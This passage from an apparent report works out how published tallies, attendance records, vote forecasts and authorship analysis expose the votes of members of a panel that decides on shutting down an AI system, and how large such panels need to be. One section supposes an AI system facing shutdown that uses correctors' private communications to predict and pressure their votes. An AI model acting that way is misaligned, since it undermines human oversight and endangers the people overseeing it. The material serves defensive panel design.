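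If a corrector's decision whether to obey a coercer doesn't depend on the evidence, the corrector's vote is no longer a clue to how the colleagues voted. For a coercer who can't tell clear cases from ambiguous ones, δ is then 0.36, slightly lower than the table's figure. For a coercer who has read the incident report and can tell them apart, δ is 0.375 in the ambiguous cases and 0.66 in the clear ones.

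## How outside knowledge and repeated votes narrow the guess

Suppose a coercer has bribed two members of a five-member panel to vote against shutdown, and the panel announces a 3–2 vote in favor. Subtracting the two known votes leaves 3–0, so the coercer can conclude that the other three members all voted yes. An outsider who knew nothing about the members could give each of them only a 60% chance of having voted yes.

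A coercer who knows how the bribed members voted can subtract their votes from the tally, whether they voted yes or no. This leaves the tally of a smaller panel, which is more likely to be unanimous. Even knowing one vote helps, because if the coercer knows that one member voted no in the 3–2 result, three of the other four must have voted yes, and the probability that each of them voted yes rises from 60% to 75%.

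The secret ballot still gives some protection, because a bribed member cannot prove how they voted. If one of the two took the money and voted yes while a member outside the coercer's control voted no, the tally would still be 3–2. But a 4–1 tally would prove that at least one of the two had disobeyed the coercer.

Someone who runs the voting software may be able to learn how a person voted without bribing anyone. Cortier and Lallemand (2018), in *Voting*, describe a server that stores encrypted ballots it cannot read. A dishonest operator keeps Alice's ballot and replaces all the others with ballots of the operator's choosing. Once the officials who hold the decryption key publish the result, the operator subtracts the invented votes and learns how Alice voted. On a panel of five, the operator has to replace only four ballots. A public election requires replacing many more, although Cortier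 and Lallemand note that some polling stations have only 20 voters. They prove that a system cannot keep votes private from a dishonest operator unless voters can check that it counted their own ballots.

They also mention an attack in which someone copies Alice's encrypted ballot and casts the copy as their own. If a bribed corrector did this on a panel of five, Alice's side would have at least two votes. A 4–1 tally for shutdown would then prove that she voted yes.

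### What dissenters can work out together

Kuriwaki and colleagues measure local revelation by α, the smallest number of voters who could deduce everyone else's votes by sharing their own. In a 4–1 vote, the lone dissenter can deduce the other four votes without help, so α is 1. In a 3–2 vote, the two dissenters can deduce the other three votes if they tell each other how they voted, so α is 2.

In Maricopa County, Kuriwaki and colleagues found that local revelation with α = 1 would add 1,225 people to the 1,088 whom the county's reporting exposed to everyone. Allowing for pairs who share their votes, such as married couples, raises the addition to 2,436. If the county released every ballot, the addition for pairs would be 5,408.

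These are tiny fractions of two million voters, but such exposure is normal on a small panel. The table gives the chance that the losing side has at most α members, assuming each corrector independently has a 90% chance of voting yes.

| Panel size | Unanimous, so anyone can tell | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 100% |
| 9 | 39% | 77% | 95% |
| 15 | 21% | 55% | 82% |

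On a panel of five, the losing side has at most two members, so it never takes more than two people to reconstruct the whole vote. Kuriwaki and colleagues point out that this works only if the voters can credibly tell each other how they voted. Neighbors in a precinct may have no reason to discuss their votes, but correctors who have just spent a day arguing about a shutdown probably know who was on which side. A coercer who persuades one of them to talk may get a fairly accurate account of all five positions and can then check it against the tally.

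### Comparing one ballot with the next

Kuriwaki and colleagues studied single elections and note that an election happens only once. A shutdown panel might vote on the same AI system every month, which would give outsiders a series of tallies to compare.

Suppose Eve is one of five correctors who vote 2–3 on a shutdown, so the system keeps running. Her term ends and Farid takes her seat. A week later the panel votes again, and the result is 3–2 for shutdown. If the other four voted as they did before, Eve must have voted no and Farid yes. If the number of yes votes had fallen by one, the reverse would be true. If it had stayed the same, an outsider would know only that the two had voted alike.

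An absence reveals more about a member's vote than a replacement does. If Eve misses the second ballot without being replaced and nobody else changes sides, the vote missing from the tally is hers. A 2–2 result shows that she voted no the first time, and a 1–3 result shows that she voted yes.

Outsiders usually can't be sure that nobody else changed sides. Suppose each of the four continuing members has a 10% chance of switching between ballots, and an outsider knows nothing else about anyone. After the result moves from 2–3 to 3–2, the outsider can be 84% sure that Eve voted no, up from 60% after the first ballot, and 84% sure that Farid voted yes. The inference is strongest when a panel repeats a vote on the same evidence, and weaker when it reconvenes because of a new incident, which could change several minds at once.

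A longer record can reveal that a corrector always dissents. Suppose one member votes no every time, while the other four each vote yes 90% of the time. The panel never reaches 5–0 in 20 ballots, although five members who each voted yes 90% of the time would have done so about 12 times. An outsider can infer that someone dissents steadily. If the same five people attend every meeting, the tallies alone can't identify that person, because they would look the same whoever it was.

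Attendance records can reveal who the dissenter is. The panel can vote 4–0 for shutdown only when the dissenter is away, and it does so in 66% of those votes. After two absences, an outsider therefore has an 88% chance of having seen at least one 4–0 result and identified the dissenter by checking who was missing. If the panel published each decision but kept its tallies secret, outsiders would have much weaker evidence.

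### Forecasting votes from past behavior

A coercer can also estimate how people will vote. Most of the research on this concerns the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices vote publicly and explain themselves at length. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) used a statistical model to correctly predict 71.9% of the justices' votes over two centuries, using only data from before each decision. According to *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on using AI in dispute resolution, an older method by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo was right 83% of the time. It ignored the content of the cases and predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the votes in earlier cases. A coercer with informants on a panel could similarly combine known votes with past ones to predict the rest.

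Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on about 9,000 votes, together with court filings and transcripts of oral arguments. The model correctly forecast 74% of votes in the term that began in October 2024, which was not in its training data. Always guessing that a justice would vote to reverse the lower court would have scored 65%, and a website that pools human forecasts scored about 80%. The human forecasters could read outside commentary and wait until just before each decision, whereas the model had to make its forecasts when oral argument ended.

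Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 86% of the votes of Justices Sotomayor and Jackson but only 67% of Justice Alito's. Its probabilities were also fairly reliable, so a user could tell firm votes from doubtful ones. Cases decided in June, which are often the most controversial of the term, were the most predictable. Sotomayor has said that AI forecasts of the Court's rulings show "we're way too predictable" (Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*).

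General-purpose language models can make such forecasts without special training. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four of them on every case argued in the following term. They concluded that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological divisions and had little to do with legal analysis. This matters to a lawyer who wants advice, but a coercer can use any correct forecast. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, so a coercer who relied on them would underestimate how often a panel agrees.

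Past written opinions can help predict how a justice will vote. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models turn a justice's past opinions into a profile of fourteen tendencies, such as the justice's position between natural law and legal positivism. Ten models then predicted the justice's vote in a new case from the profile and the facts, without the justice's name. The test used one majority and one dissenting author from each case, so a model without the profile would score exactly 50%. With it, the models averaged 61.7%, and the best reached 71.2%.

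On average, they were right about 83% of the justices who wrote for the majority but only 41% of those who wrote a dissent. If the same were true of a shutdown panel, a coercer's forecasts would be least reliable for the members who dissented.

Other researchers have modeled whole committees. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025), for example, gives each member's model access to that member's posts on Twitter. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built AI personas of 17 of the 19 participants in the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates, each with a short biography and a searchable collection of that person's statements. Together the personas predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates with 69% accuracy, compared with 47% for the base rate. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, simulated the committee's debates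 and reached 93.75% accuracy for its meetings in 2023 and 2024. Both studies measured accuracy on the committee's decision, which a model can predict correctly while being wrong about individual members.

Nearly a third of Helm and Dassori's material came from meeting transcripts that name each speaker, which the Federal Reserve releases after five years. If a shutdown panel did the same, it would protect members at the time of the vote, but after five years outsiders could use the transcripts to help predict the votes of anyone still on the panel.

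A new shutdown panel would be harder to forecast than the Supreme Court because it would have few or no past votes. Stiglitz warns that even the Court's record is too thin for reliable forecasts on rare subjects. Correctors who had spent years writing about AI risk would be easier to forecast.

### Identifying who wrote the reasons

Panels often publish reasons for their decisions, and the writing style of unsigned reasons can still point to their author. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace attributed the disputed *Federalist Papers* to James Madison by comparing how often he and Alexander Hamilton used common words such as "upon". A corrector's published articles or speeches can be compared with a panel's reasons in the same way.

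Identifying who wrote the majority's reasons reveals a vote, because the writer almost certainly voted with the majority. Suppose a panel votes 3–2 for shutdown and one of the three writes the reasons. If the writing style makes an outsider with no other information 70% sure that Eve wrote them, the probability that she voted yes rises from 60% to 85%. The 85% is the 70% chance that she is the writer plus half of the remaining 30%, since two of the four members who did not write the reasons also voted yes.

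Opinions, like style, can identify an author. Helm and Dassori asked their 17 personas the same 30 questions about monetary policy and trained a simple classifier to match each answer to its persona. When the prompts included only a biography, the classifier was right 13% of the time, against about 6% by chance. Adding three relevant statements by the real person to each prompt raised the rate to 48%.

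An AI model wrote all of those answers, so the 48% does not measure how often a classifier could identify the human author of a panel's unsigned reasons. People may have more distinctive writing habits than their personas, but they can also disguise them, and colleagues may edit the draft. The result is better evidence that a person's known positions can set them apart. The easiest persona to identify, at 93%, was that of a recently appointed regional bank president with the smallest collection of statements. Helm and Dassori suggest that the chair and governors were harder to tell apart because their views are so similar. If that holds for correctors, a member with unusual views would be easier to identify than one who has written more but agrees with the others.

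A panel could have its staff write the reasons for its decisions, or have every member revise them. Either approach would hide a member's habits of phrasing better than it would hide an argument that only that member had ever made.

### An AI system that knows the members

An AI system facing shutdown might have far more information about correctors than a court forecaster has about judges. If correctors used the system to draft emails or prepare for meetings, it could have seen their private views on the shutdown.

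Suppose the system expects three members to vote yes and two to vote no, and each forecast has an 80% chance of being right. Human forecasters were about that accurate in predicting the votes of Supreme Court justices. If the errors are independent, the system has a 33% chance of being right about all five members before the panel announces anything. That chance rises to 50% if the panel announces a shutdown without a tally, and to 72% if it publishes a 3–2 tally for shutdown. If each forecast were 95% accurate, the chance would be 77% even if the panel published nothing.

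Rules about publishing results can prevent the increase that follows an announcement, but they cannot weaken the prior. Controlling when outsiders learn who will decide, a measure Stiglitz discusses, could weaken it. Some US federal appeals courts name the judges about two months before a hearing, and others wait until the morning of the hearing. A shutdown panel could draw its members by lot from a large pool shortly before the vote, which would give a coercer less time to study them. It could also keep its members' communications away from the system they might shut down.

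Publication rules matter for the tally because a tally reveals more about a member's vote when the colleagues' votes are easier to predict. With the 80% forecasts, each member's δ is about 0.5, compared with 0.375 if the colleagues' votes are coin tosses.

A forecast of what correctors believe is also a poor guide to how they vote under threat. Even if the system were 95% sure that a corrector favors shutdown, it would need evidence from the ballot to tell whether its threat had changed that person's vote.

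## How a coercer acts on what the result shows

Suppose a coercer orders one of five correctors to vote against a shutdown that the corrector favors, and threatens to harm them if the published tally suggests that they disobeyed. Obeying lowers the corrector's risk of harm by at most δ, the measure of how well an observer can tell that member's yes vote from a no vote. A corrector who weighs this against the value of voting by conscience will obey if

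δ × H > V

where H is the threatened harm and V is the value of voting by conscience.

V has two parts. The first, c, is how much the corrector would dislike voting against their own judgment, as many people would even if their vote made no difference. The second depends on u, which is how much it matters to the corrector that the system is shut down. Their vote is decisive only if the other four panel members split 2–2. If D is the chance of that, then V = c + D × u.

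To compare the corrector's motives, we can value each in dollars. Suppose the coercer threatens a loss of $100,000, and the corrector would pay $20,000 to avoid voting against their conscience and $500,000 to see the system shut down. Whether the corrector obeys then depends on how predictable their colleagues are.

| | Colleagues each 90% likely to vote yes | Colleagues each 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
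| δ | 0.66 | 0.375 |
| Chance that the vote is decisive (D) | 4.9% | 37.5% |
| Expected loss avoided by obeying (δ × H) | $65,600 | $37,500 |
| Value of voting by conscience (V) | $44,300 | $207,500 |
| The corrector's choice | Obeys | Votes for shutdown |

The same person gives in to the same threat on one panel and defies it on the other. When strong evidence of danger makes colleagues' votes predictable, δ is higher and the corrector's vote is less likely to change the outcome. The corrector can then reasonably think that the system will be shut down anyway and that defying the threat would only get them hurt.

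### The price of a bribed decision

In such a clear case, a coercer who wants to keep the system running needs to change at least three votes. Once several members have received threats or offers, none of them can assume that the others will vote as they normally would. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) models this problem for bribery. In the model, a briber promises to pay each voter a sum of money if the published result meets some condition, such as a winning margin above 10%. Each voter knows their own preference but only the likely range of everyone else's. A computer then searches for a stable pattern, in which each voter's choice is the best response to what the others are likely to do.

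A voter in this model takes the bribe when δ times the bribe is at least D × u. The paper calls δ the "bribe margin" and leaves out c, so its voters have no qualms about the vote itself. The *B-privacy* of a publication rule is the smallest total that the briber must promise to reach a chosen chance of success. The more the rule leaks, the lower this total is.

If a panel published only its outcome, one member's vote would affect what the public sees only when it was decisive, so δ would equal D. The two would cancel, and a bribe would have to match u, which is $500,000 for a corrector without qualms. If the panel published its tally and each colleague was 90% likely to vote yes, a bribe of about $37,000 would be enough.

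Breckenridge and colleagues also connect this price to posteriors. For each possible result, they divide the posterior probability of a yes vote by its prior, do the same for a no vote, and keep the smaller ratio as a measure of *plausible deniability*. The average of this measure over all results, weighted by their probability, equals 1 − δ. On a panel of five coin-toss voters, the ratio is 0.8 after a 3–2 vote, 0.4 after 4–1 and zero after 5–0. The average is 0.625, which matches a δ of 0.375.

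Researchers tested publication rules on past votes in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote in proportion to the cryptocurrency tokens they hold. They simulated a briber who wanted a 90% chance of reversing each of 3,582 decisions. On average, publishing only the winner made bribery 2.9 times as expensive as publishing everyone's vote, and adding random noise to the tally while still naming the true winner made it at least 1.5 times as expensive. Where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the decision, these multiples were 14.2 and 4.1.

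These multiples are a poor guide to the savings on a shutdown panel. Many DAOs have one or two members with enough tokens to decide a vote, so hiding the tally does little to protect those DAOs. A panel with equal votes doesn't have that problem, but a panel of five is too small to belong to the group with the larger multiples, since three switched votes reverse even a 5–0 result. Unequal votes are also worth avoiding because they can reveal how a member voted. If a five-member panel gave its chair one and a half votes, a tally of 3.5–2 would show that the chair voted with the majority.

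### Paying only for decisive votes

Breckenridge and colleagues count the money a briber promises, but the briber may end up paying much less. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes control a committee's decision for almost nothing, but only if the outsider can pay a different amount for decisive votes than for other votes.

A 2004 draft of Dal Bó's paper gives the example of three neighbors who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses. All three neighbors would hate this, and two votes are enough to approve the sale. The developer promises each neighbor a penny for a yes vote, plus enough to cover their whole loss if that vote is decisive.

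Each neighbor then does better by voting yes, whatever the other two do. If the other two vote the same way, the neighbor's vote can't change the outcome, but a yes vote still earns the penny. If they split, a yes vote approves the sale, but the developer more than makes up for the neighbor's loss. So all three vote yes. Because the result is 3–0, no vote was decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies.

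Promising one another beforehand to vote no doesn't help the neighbors, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. They would need a binding agreement. The trick works on committees of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. If approval requires everyone's vote, every yes vote is decisive when the proposal passes, so the developer has to pay all of them. On a shutdown panel, a unanimity rule would protect only against someone who wanted the system shut down, because they would have to win over every corrector. Someone who wanted it kept running would need only one.

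For this offer to work, the briber has to see how each member voted, not just the published margin. Suppose a developer wants a panel of five to vote against shutdown and promises to pay every member if the result is 3–2 in its favor. A member who expects three colleagues to vote against shutdown can then earn the money by voting for it, which turns a 4–1 result into 3–2.

When votes are secret, the briber's simplest remaining offer is to pay members if the panel reaches the outcome the briber wants. Dal Bó shows that the briber must then promise a majority of members slightly more than their full loss, and must actually pay it. For the three neighbors, this costs just over twice what one of them stands to lose. For five correctors who each value a shutdown at $500,000, it costs just over $1.5 million. Secrecy therefore makes an almost free bribe expensive, as long as the votes stay secret.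 A briber with informants on the losing side might still be able to reward decisive votes.

Bribery also costs more if members dislike casting the wrong vote, because the briber has to compensate each of them for that even when no vote is decisive. With the $20,000 from the earlier example, a briber who could see every vote would pay five correctors about $100,000 in total. That is still much less than the $2.5 million the five would together lose by their own valuation.

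Dal Bó's result is theoretical, and it depends on members believing that the briber would pay a large sum if a vote proved decisive. A rival briber can also make capture expensive, and a shutdown panel might well attract bribers on both sides. Dal Bó offers the model as one possible explanation for why some interest groups spend so little to win valuable political favors, but that is at best indirect evidence. A coercer who threatens every member doesn't need an offer like the briber's to keep expenses down, because if they all obey, there are no threats to carry out.

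*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) reaches a related conclusion about a briber who makes offers in public. The briber spends least by offering small bribes to a large majority of the committee, well beyond the number of votes needed. Each member accepts because they expect the proposal to pass anyway. In this model, larger committees are cheaper to bribe, while diverse members and a higher majority requirement raise the cost. Adding correctors therefore makes each vote harder to infer, but it also gives each corrector less reason to think their vote matters.

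### Vote buying at small polling stations

The best evidence that people act on published totals comes from elections. *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation* (Rueda 2017) proposes that vote buying survives in developing democracies despite the secret ballot because brokers, who buy votes on a candidate's behalf, make later payments depend on the published results. This gives voters a reason to comply only when the results cover small groups. Using reports from election monitors and citizens, along with survey data from Colombia, Rueda found more vote buying where the average polling station was smaller.

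Small stations might be more common in poor or remote places where people buy votes for other reasons. Rueda and Ruiz, in *Political Agency, Election Quality, and Corruption* (2020), addressed this by using a Colombian rule that limits most polling stations to 400 registered voters. A precinct with 400 voters has one station, but a precinct with 410 needs two, averaging 205 each. They compared municipalities just below and just above multiples of 400, which should otherwise be much alike, and used the difference in station size to isolate the effects of vote buying on how mayors behaved. A 10% increase in reports of vote buying raised the chance that authorities would prosecute the mayor for misconduct in office by 4.8 percentage points, and the chance that they would remove the mayor by 2.6 points. This follow-up does not independently replicate the earlier finding, since it comes from the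 same country and also relies on citizens' reports.

In Italian local elections, voters can choose an individual candidate for the town council, and candidates learn how many votes they received at each polling station. Caselli and Falco (2019), in *Your Vote is (no) Secret!*, report that stations had about 700 voters on average, but a typical council candidate got fewer than 20 votes at each. A candidate who gets no votes at a station knows that everyone who voted there chose someone else, including those who had promised their support. Retaliation usually means withholding a favor, such as help with a hospital waiting list.

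Caselli and Falco expected this to benefit sitting councillors, who have more favors to withhold. In records of councillors in all Italian municipalities from 1989 to 2015, they found that councillors were more likely to keep their seats where polling stations had fewer voters. Among similar towns within a province, 10% more voters per station lowered the chance of re-election by 0.6 percentage points. When they followed the same towns over time, the drop was 6.6 points. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. They could not observe any threats, or tell councillors who lost from those who chose not to run. But the effect was stronger in towns with weaker civic engagement, where they expect personal favors to matter more.

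These polling stations had hundreds of voters. If 400 people voted by coin toss, δ for any one of them would be about 0.04, roughly a tenth of its value on a panel of five. Local brokers can predict their neighbors' votes better than a coin toss would, but they probably still learn little from the result about how most individuals voted. They can manage without knowing because they can reward or punish a whole neighborhood.

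Rueda, Grossman and Ge (2025), in *Do More Disaggregated Electoral Results Deter Aggregation Fraud?*, studied 123 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2020 and found that publishing results for smaller units went along with less fraud in the counting. They found no accompanying rise in violence or in the trading of favors for votes. The study is a weak test of what happens in very small groups, because it uses experts' ratings of whole countries and many of the changes it covers would have left large numbers of voters in each unit. It does suggest that withholding detailed results can make it easier for vote counters to cheat.

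### Punishing the whole panel

A coercer can threaten to punish all five correctors if they shut the system down. To carry out the threat, the coercer needs to know only the outcome and the correctors' names. Hiding the tally doesn't prevent this, and the panel could hardly hide a shutdown from the system's users.

The threat has to be larger, however, because obeying lowers a corrector's risk of punishment only by D, the chance that their vote is decisive. A corrector will give in if D × H is greater than c + D × u, or equivalently if H is greater than u + c/D. For the corrector in the earlier example, whose colleagues are each 90% likely to vote yes, the threatened loss would have to exceed about $912,000. If the panel published its tally and the coercer used it to target that corrector alone, a threat of about $68,000 would be enough. Hiding the tally would therefore stop a coercer who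 could credibly threaten only the smaller loss, but not a government that could imprison all five members.

Publishing the tally also means the coercer could make a harsher group threat, to punish everyone unless the panel votes unanimously against shutdown. A corrector who expects the other four to obey knows that a yes vote would get all five punished without shutting the system down. That corrector weighs the threatened $100,000 against only the $20,000 that voting by conscience is worth to them. The threat depends on what the members expect of one another, because a corrector who thinks somebody else will defy the coercer gains nothing by obeying.

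Dal Bó notes that bribes that depend on vote shares have a similar weakness, because they need publicity to work. A briber who wanted to rig a general election would probably have to advertise them in the mass media, but a coercer could inform five correctors with one email.

Group threats can turn members against one another. A corrector who wants to give in has a reason to press the others to do the same, and one who wants to resist may feel responsible for what happens to colleagues and their families. This pressure from colleagues could be greater than any the coercer applies directly.

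Collective punishment can also be lawful. In one of Dal Bó's models, the public sees that a committee has approved a bad project but can't tell which members took bribes, so it replaces all of them, including any who voted against the project. A government that disliked a shutdown could do the same by dissolving the panel or declining to reappoint its members, without asking how anyone voted.

### Fear of a weak inference

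A small δ gives little protection against a severe threat. On a panel of 99 coin-toss voters, δ is about 0.08. Suppose a coercer threatens violence that a corrector would pay $5 million to avoid. Obeying is worth up to $400,000, while voting by conscience is worth only about $60,000, using the same $20,000 and $500,000 as before. The corrector gives in even though the tally reveals very little about any one vote.

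Correctors also act on what they believe a coercer can learn, which may be more than the coercer can actually learn. A coercer might claim to have an informant on the panel or access to the voting software, and a corrector usually can't check. Caselli and Falco cite US survey research by Gerber and colleagues (2013), which found that doubts about ballot secrecy may affect how people vote. Nobody has to make a threat if the corrector can already imagine the consequences, as a junior officer can when sitting on a court-martial with superiors.

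A coercer who punishes on weak evidence will often punish those who obeyed. Suppose the other four members of a panel vote by coin toss, and the coercer punishes the corrector whenever the panel votes for shutdown. The corrector has a 69% risk of being punished after voting yes and a 31% risk after voting no. If the coercer became so suspicious that the risk was 90% either way, the corrector would be more frightened but would have no reason to obey, because a threat changes votes only if correctors believe obeying will make them safer.

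## Minimum panel sizes

Adding members makes each vote harder to infer from a published tally. To choose a size, a designer has to decide how much leakage to accept, estimate how lopsided the votes will be, and calculate how many members the panel needs.

### From a target for δ to a panel size

When members vote independently, δ is the probability of the most likely count among one member's colleagues. If each of the n − 1 colleagues votes yes with probability p, their count has a standard deviation of √((n − 1)p(1 − p)). On all but the smallest panels the possible counts follow a bell curve, and the height of its peak is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. So

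δ ≈ 1/√(2π(n − 1)p(1 − p))

and solving for n gives

n ≈ 1 + 1/(2πp(1 − p)δ²)

Suppose the designer wants a δ of 0.1, so an observer who starts from a 50% prior will guess a member's vote correctly 55% of the time. If each colleague is equally likely to vote either way, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the panel needs about 65 members. If each colleague is 90% likely to vote one way, p(1 − p) is 0.09 and the panel needs about 180. The table gives the smallest odd-sized panel that meets each target.

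| Target for δ | Colleagues each 50% likely to vote yes | Colleagues each 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 179 |
| 0.05 | 257 | about 710 |

The target should depend on the threats members are likely to face. A corrector obeys a coercer when δ × H is greater than V, the value of voting by conscience. On a large panel where everyone expects a lopsided vote, one member's vote almost never decides anything, so V shrinks to the corrector's dislike of voting against their own judgment, which was worth $20,000 in the earlier example. Protecting this corrector from a threatened loss of $100,000 requires a δ below 0.2, which takes about 47 members. Protecting them from the earlier threat of violence, which they would pay $5 million to avoid, requires a δ below 0.004, which takes more than 110,000 members. A larger panel can therefore protect members from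 modest threats, such as a lost contract or a blocked promotion, but not from severe ones.

### Making unanimity rare

As the panel grows, the chance of a unanimous vote falls much faster than δ. If each member is 90% likely to vote yes, every added member multiplies the chance of unanimity by about 0.9, so it is below 1% on a panel of 44. But δ on that panel would still be 0.20.

The minimum size depends heavily on how predictable the members are. If each member is 70% likely to vote yes, a panel needs only 13 members to keep the chance of a unanimous vote below 1%. At 95% it needs 90, and at 99%, which is possible in a very clear emergency, it needs 459.

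Kuriwaki and colleagues set a stricter target using their formula for the expected number of disclosed votes. In a two-way contest where each voter is 70% likely to choose the leading candidate, this number falls below 0.01 once a group has 22 voters and below 0.001 once it has 29. If each voter is 90% likely to choose the leader, the group needs 86 voters to get below 0.01.

Shared evidence raises the required size again. In the earlier mix of clear and ambiguous cases, each member votes yes 70% of the time overall. If votes were independent, a panel of 13 would be unanimous less than 1% of the time. Because members see the same evidence, that panel would be unanimous about 13% of the time, and 38 members would be needed to bring the rate below 1%.

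### Reporting thresholds in election law

Election officials face the same problem when only a few people in a precinct vote by a particular method. Some US states set a minimum group size for reporting such votes separately. The minimum is 5 voters in the New Mexico Administrative Code and 10 in the Nevada Administrative Code. Nevada's rule, *Reporting of returns from early voting and mail ballots*, treats reporting a smaller group separately as a violation of those voters' secrecy and requires officials to combine the group with the precinct's regular votes.

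When fewer than 30 people in a precinct use a voting method, the statute published by the Florida Senate requires officials to report zero votes for that method but include their actual votes in the precinct total. An earlier version set the threshold at 10. If only one method in a precinct falls below the threshold, anyone can recover its votes by subtracting the other methods' votes from the total, unless officials also withhold something else.

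Germany merges small groups of voters before counting their votes. Kuriwaki and colleagues give the threshold as 50 voters, but the current federal election regulations, published by the Bundeswahlleiterin (the federal returning officer), set it at 30. Guidance for the 2025 federal election from the Bayerisches Landesamt für Statistik, Bavaria's statistics office, marks the threshold of 30 as new. Bavaria's local elections have separate rules, for which the Bayerisches Innenministerium (2024) lists a provision for fewer than 50 voters.

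Under the federal rule, if fewer than 30 people have voted at a polling place, the constituency's returning officer orders the staff there to hand over the sealed ballot box, or the ballots in a sealed envelope, to another polling place in the constituency. At least three staff members accompany the ballots, and a notice on the door gives the location of the joint count. Under the Bavarian guidance, staff should warn the municipality during the afternoon if turnout looks likely to fall short, so that it can choose a second polling place in time.

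When a small group's ballots are merged with others before the count, as in the German method, nobody sees how the group voted. Redacting the results afterwards, as Kuriwaki and colleagues point out, hides votes from the public but not from the officials who do the redacting, and the secret ballot exists partly to protect voters from the government.

The next table applies these thresholds to a panel that publishes its tally, assuming each member is 90% likely to vote yes.

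| Smallest group that officials may report separately | Chance of a unanimous vote | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (New Mexico) | 59% | 0.66 |
| 10 (Nevada) | 35% | 0.39 |
| 30 (Florida and Germany) | 4% | 0.24 |

Only the highest threshold makes unanimity uncommon, and none brings δ close to 0.1. The thresholds are better suited to elections, where a coercer usually knows less about each voter and has less reason to care about any one of them.

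### What redaction cost in Maricopa County

Kuriwaki and colleagues tested different thresholds on the 2020 ballots from Maricopa County. Redacting groups with five or fewer voters would have prevented 65% of the disclosures in a full release, leaving about 1,200 of the 3,492 voters exposed. To prevent them all, the county would have had to raise the threshold to 31, which would also have redacted more than 11,000 ballots that were not at risk, or about three for every exposed ballot.

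The threshold had to be so high because a few fairly large groups had voted unanimously in at least one contest. With thousands of groups and about 60 contests, even unlikely results occurred somewhere. A shutdown panel votes far less often, but one that met every month for years could also produce rare results.

Most of the voters whose votes were revealed had cast provisional or federal-only ballots. County officials could have made the reporting groups larger, without hiding any votes, by either reporting provisional ballots as in-person votes or combining the unusual ballots into one countywide group.

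A shutdown panel has no neighboring precinct to merge its results with, but it could add up the votes from several ballots and publish only the combined count. Four ballots by a panel of five might then appear as 14–6. This would obscure the results of individual ballots, but the same five people would have cast all 20 votes, and a combined count of 20–0 would reveal every vote. If the panel redacted its tally instead, it could publish only the outcome.

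### Size floors set for other reasons

Courts have also ruled on how small a decision-making group can be, but they were mainly concerned with how well it would deliberate and whom it would represent. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with a man convicted of a misdemeanor that his five-person jury was too small. Georgia had argued that smaller juries saved money and time, but the Court found that these savings did not justify the threat that a cut from six jurors to five posed to constitutional rights. Justice Powell, joined by two colleagues, admitted that the line between five and six was hard to justify but thought that the Court had to draw one somewhere.

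Eight years earlier, in *Williams v. Florida*, the Court had allowed juries of six. In *Ballew*, it summarized that ruling as requiring a jury large enough to promote group deliberation, insulate its members from outside intimidation and provide a representative cross-section of the community. Insulating jurors from intimidation is close to the purpose of protecting correctors. But a jury's size does little to hide its members' votes on a conviction, because the Court has required unanimous verdicts in criminal cases since 2020.

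The six-person jury is now under challenge. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a Florida chiropractor had a right to twelve jurors (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*). Florida and five other states hold some criminal trials with six jurors.

Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, argue for twelve-person juries. They calculate that if 90% of a population belongs to one group, 53% of randomly chosen six-person juries will come entirely from that group, compared with 28% of twelve-person juries. The same percentages apply to unanimous yes votes on panels whose members are each 90% likely to vote yes. Twelve members may therefore be enough for a jury to include a minority in most cases, but a twelve-member panel that published its tally would reveal every member's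 vote more than a quarter of the time.

The brief also cites research in which twelve-person juries deliberated longer, raised more issues and remembered the evidence more accurately than six-person juries, though the smaller juries shared speaking time more evenly. The scholars wrote the brief in support of one side, and jurors, unlike correctors, are ordinary citizens who meet once. If the findings carry over, expanding a shutdown panel from six members to twelve would have benefits beyond a small reduction in leakage. The research does not show that these benefits continue up to 65 or 180 members.

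### The costs of a large panel

A shutdown panel may have to decide within hours. If each member has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, all members of a five-member panel will be available 59% of the time, but all members of a 65-member panel only about 0.1% of the time. The larger panel would have to act with a quorum, and the number of members who vote would determine the leakage. If 33 of the 65 voted and their colleagues were evenly split, δ would be 0.14 instead of 0.10. The panel would also have to keep the attendance list secret.

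Expertise is another limit. Few people can judge evidence that an advanced AI system is dangerous, and some of those who can will work for its developer or own shares in it. As a panel grows, it has to fill more seats with people who rely on the same few experts to explain the evidence. These members will tend to vote the same way, which can undo some of the privacy gained by adding seats.

A large panel also gives a coercer more people to approach. If each member has a 2% chance of becoming an informant, a panel of five has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a panel of 65 has a 73% chance. An informant who hears the discussion can report many colleagues' positions, even if the tally reveals little. The larger panel would also have 65 households to protect.

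However, a larger panel's decision is harder to change. When each member is 90% likely to vote for shutdown, a coercer typically has to turn two or three votes on a panel of five but about 26 on a panel of 65. Each of those votes may be cheaper to buy, as Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model predicts, but a coercer who has to approach dozens of people runs a much greater risk that one of them will report the attempt.

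### Drawing a small panel in secret

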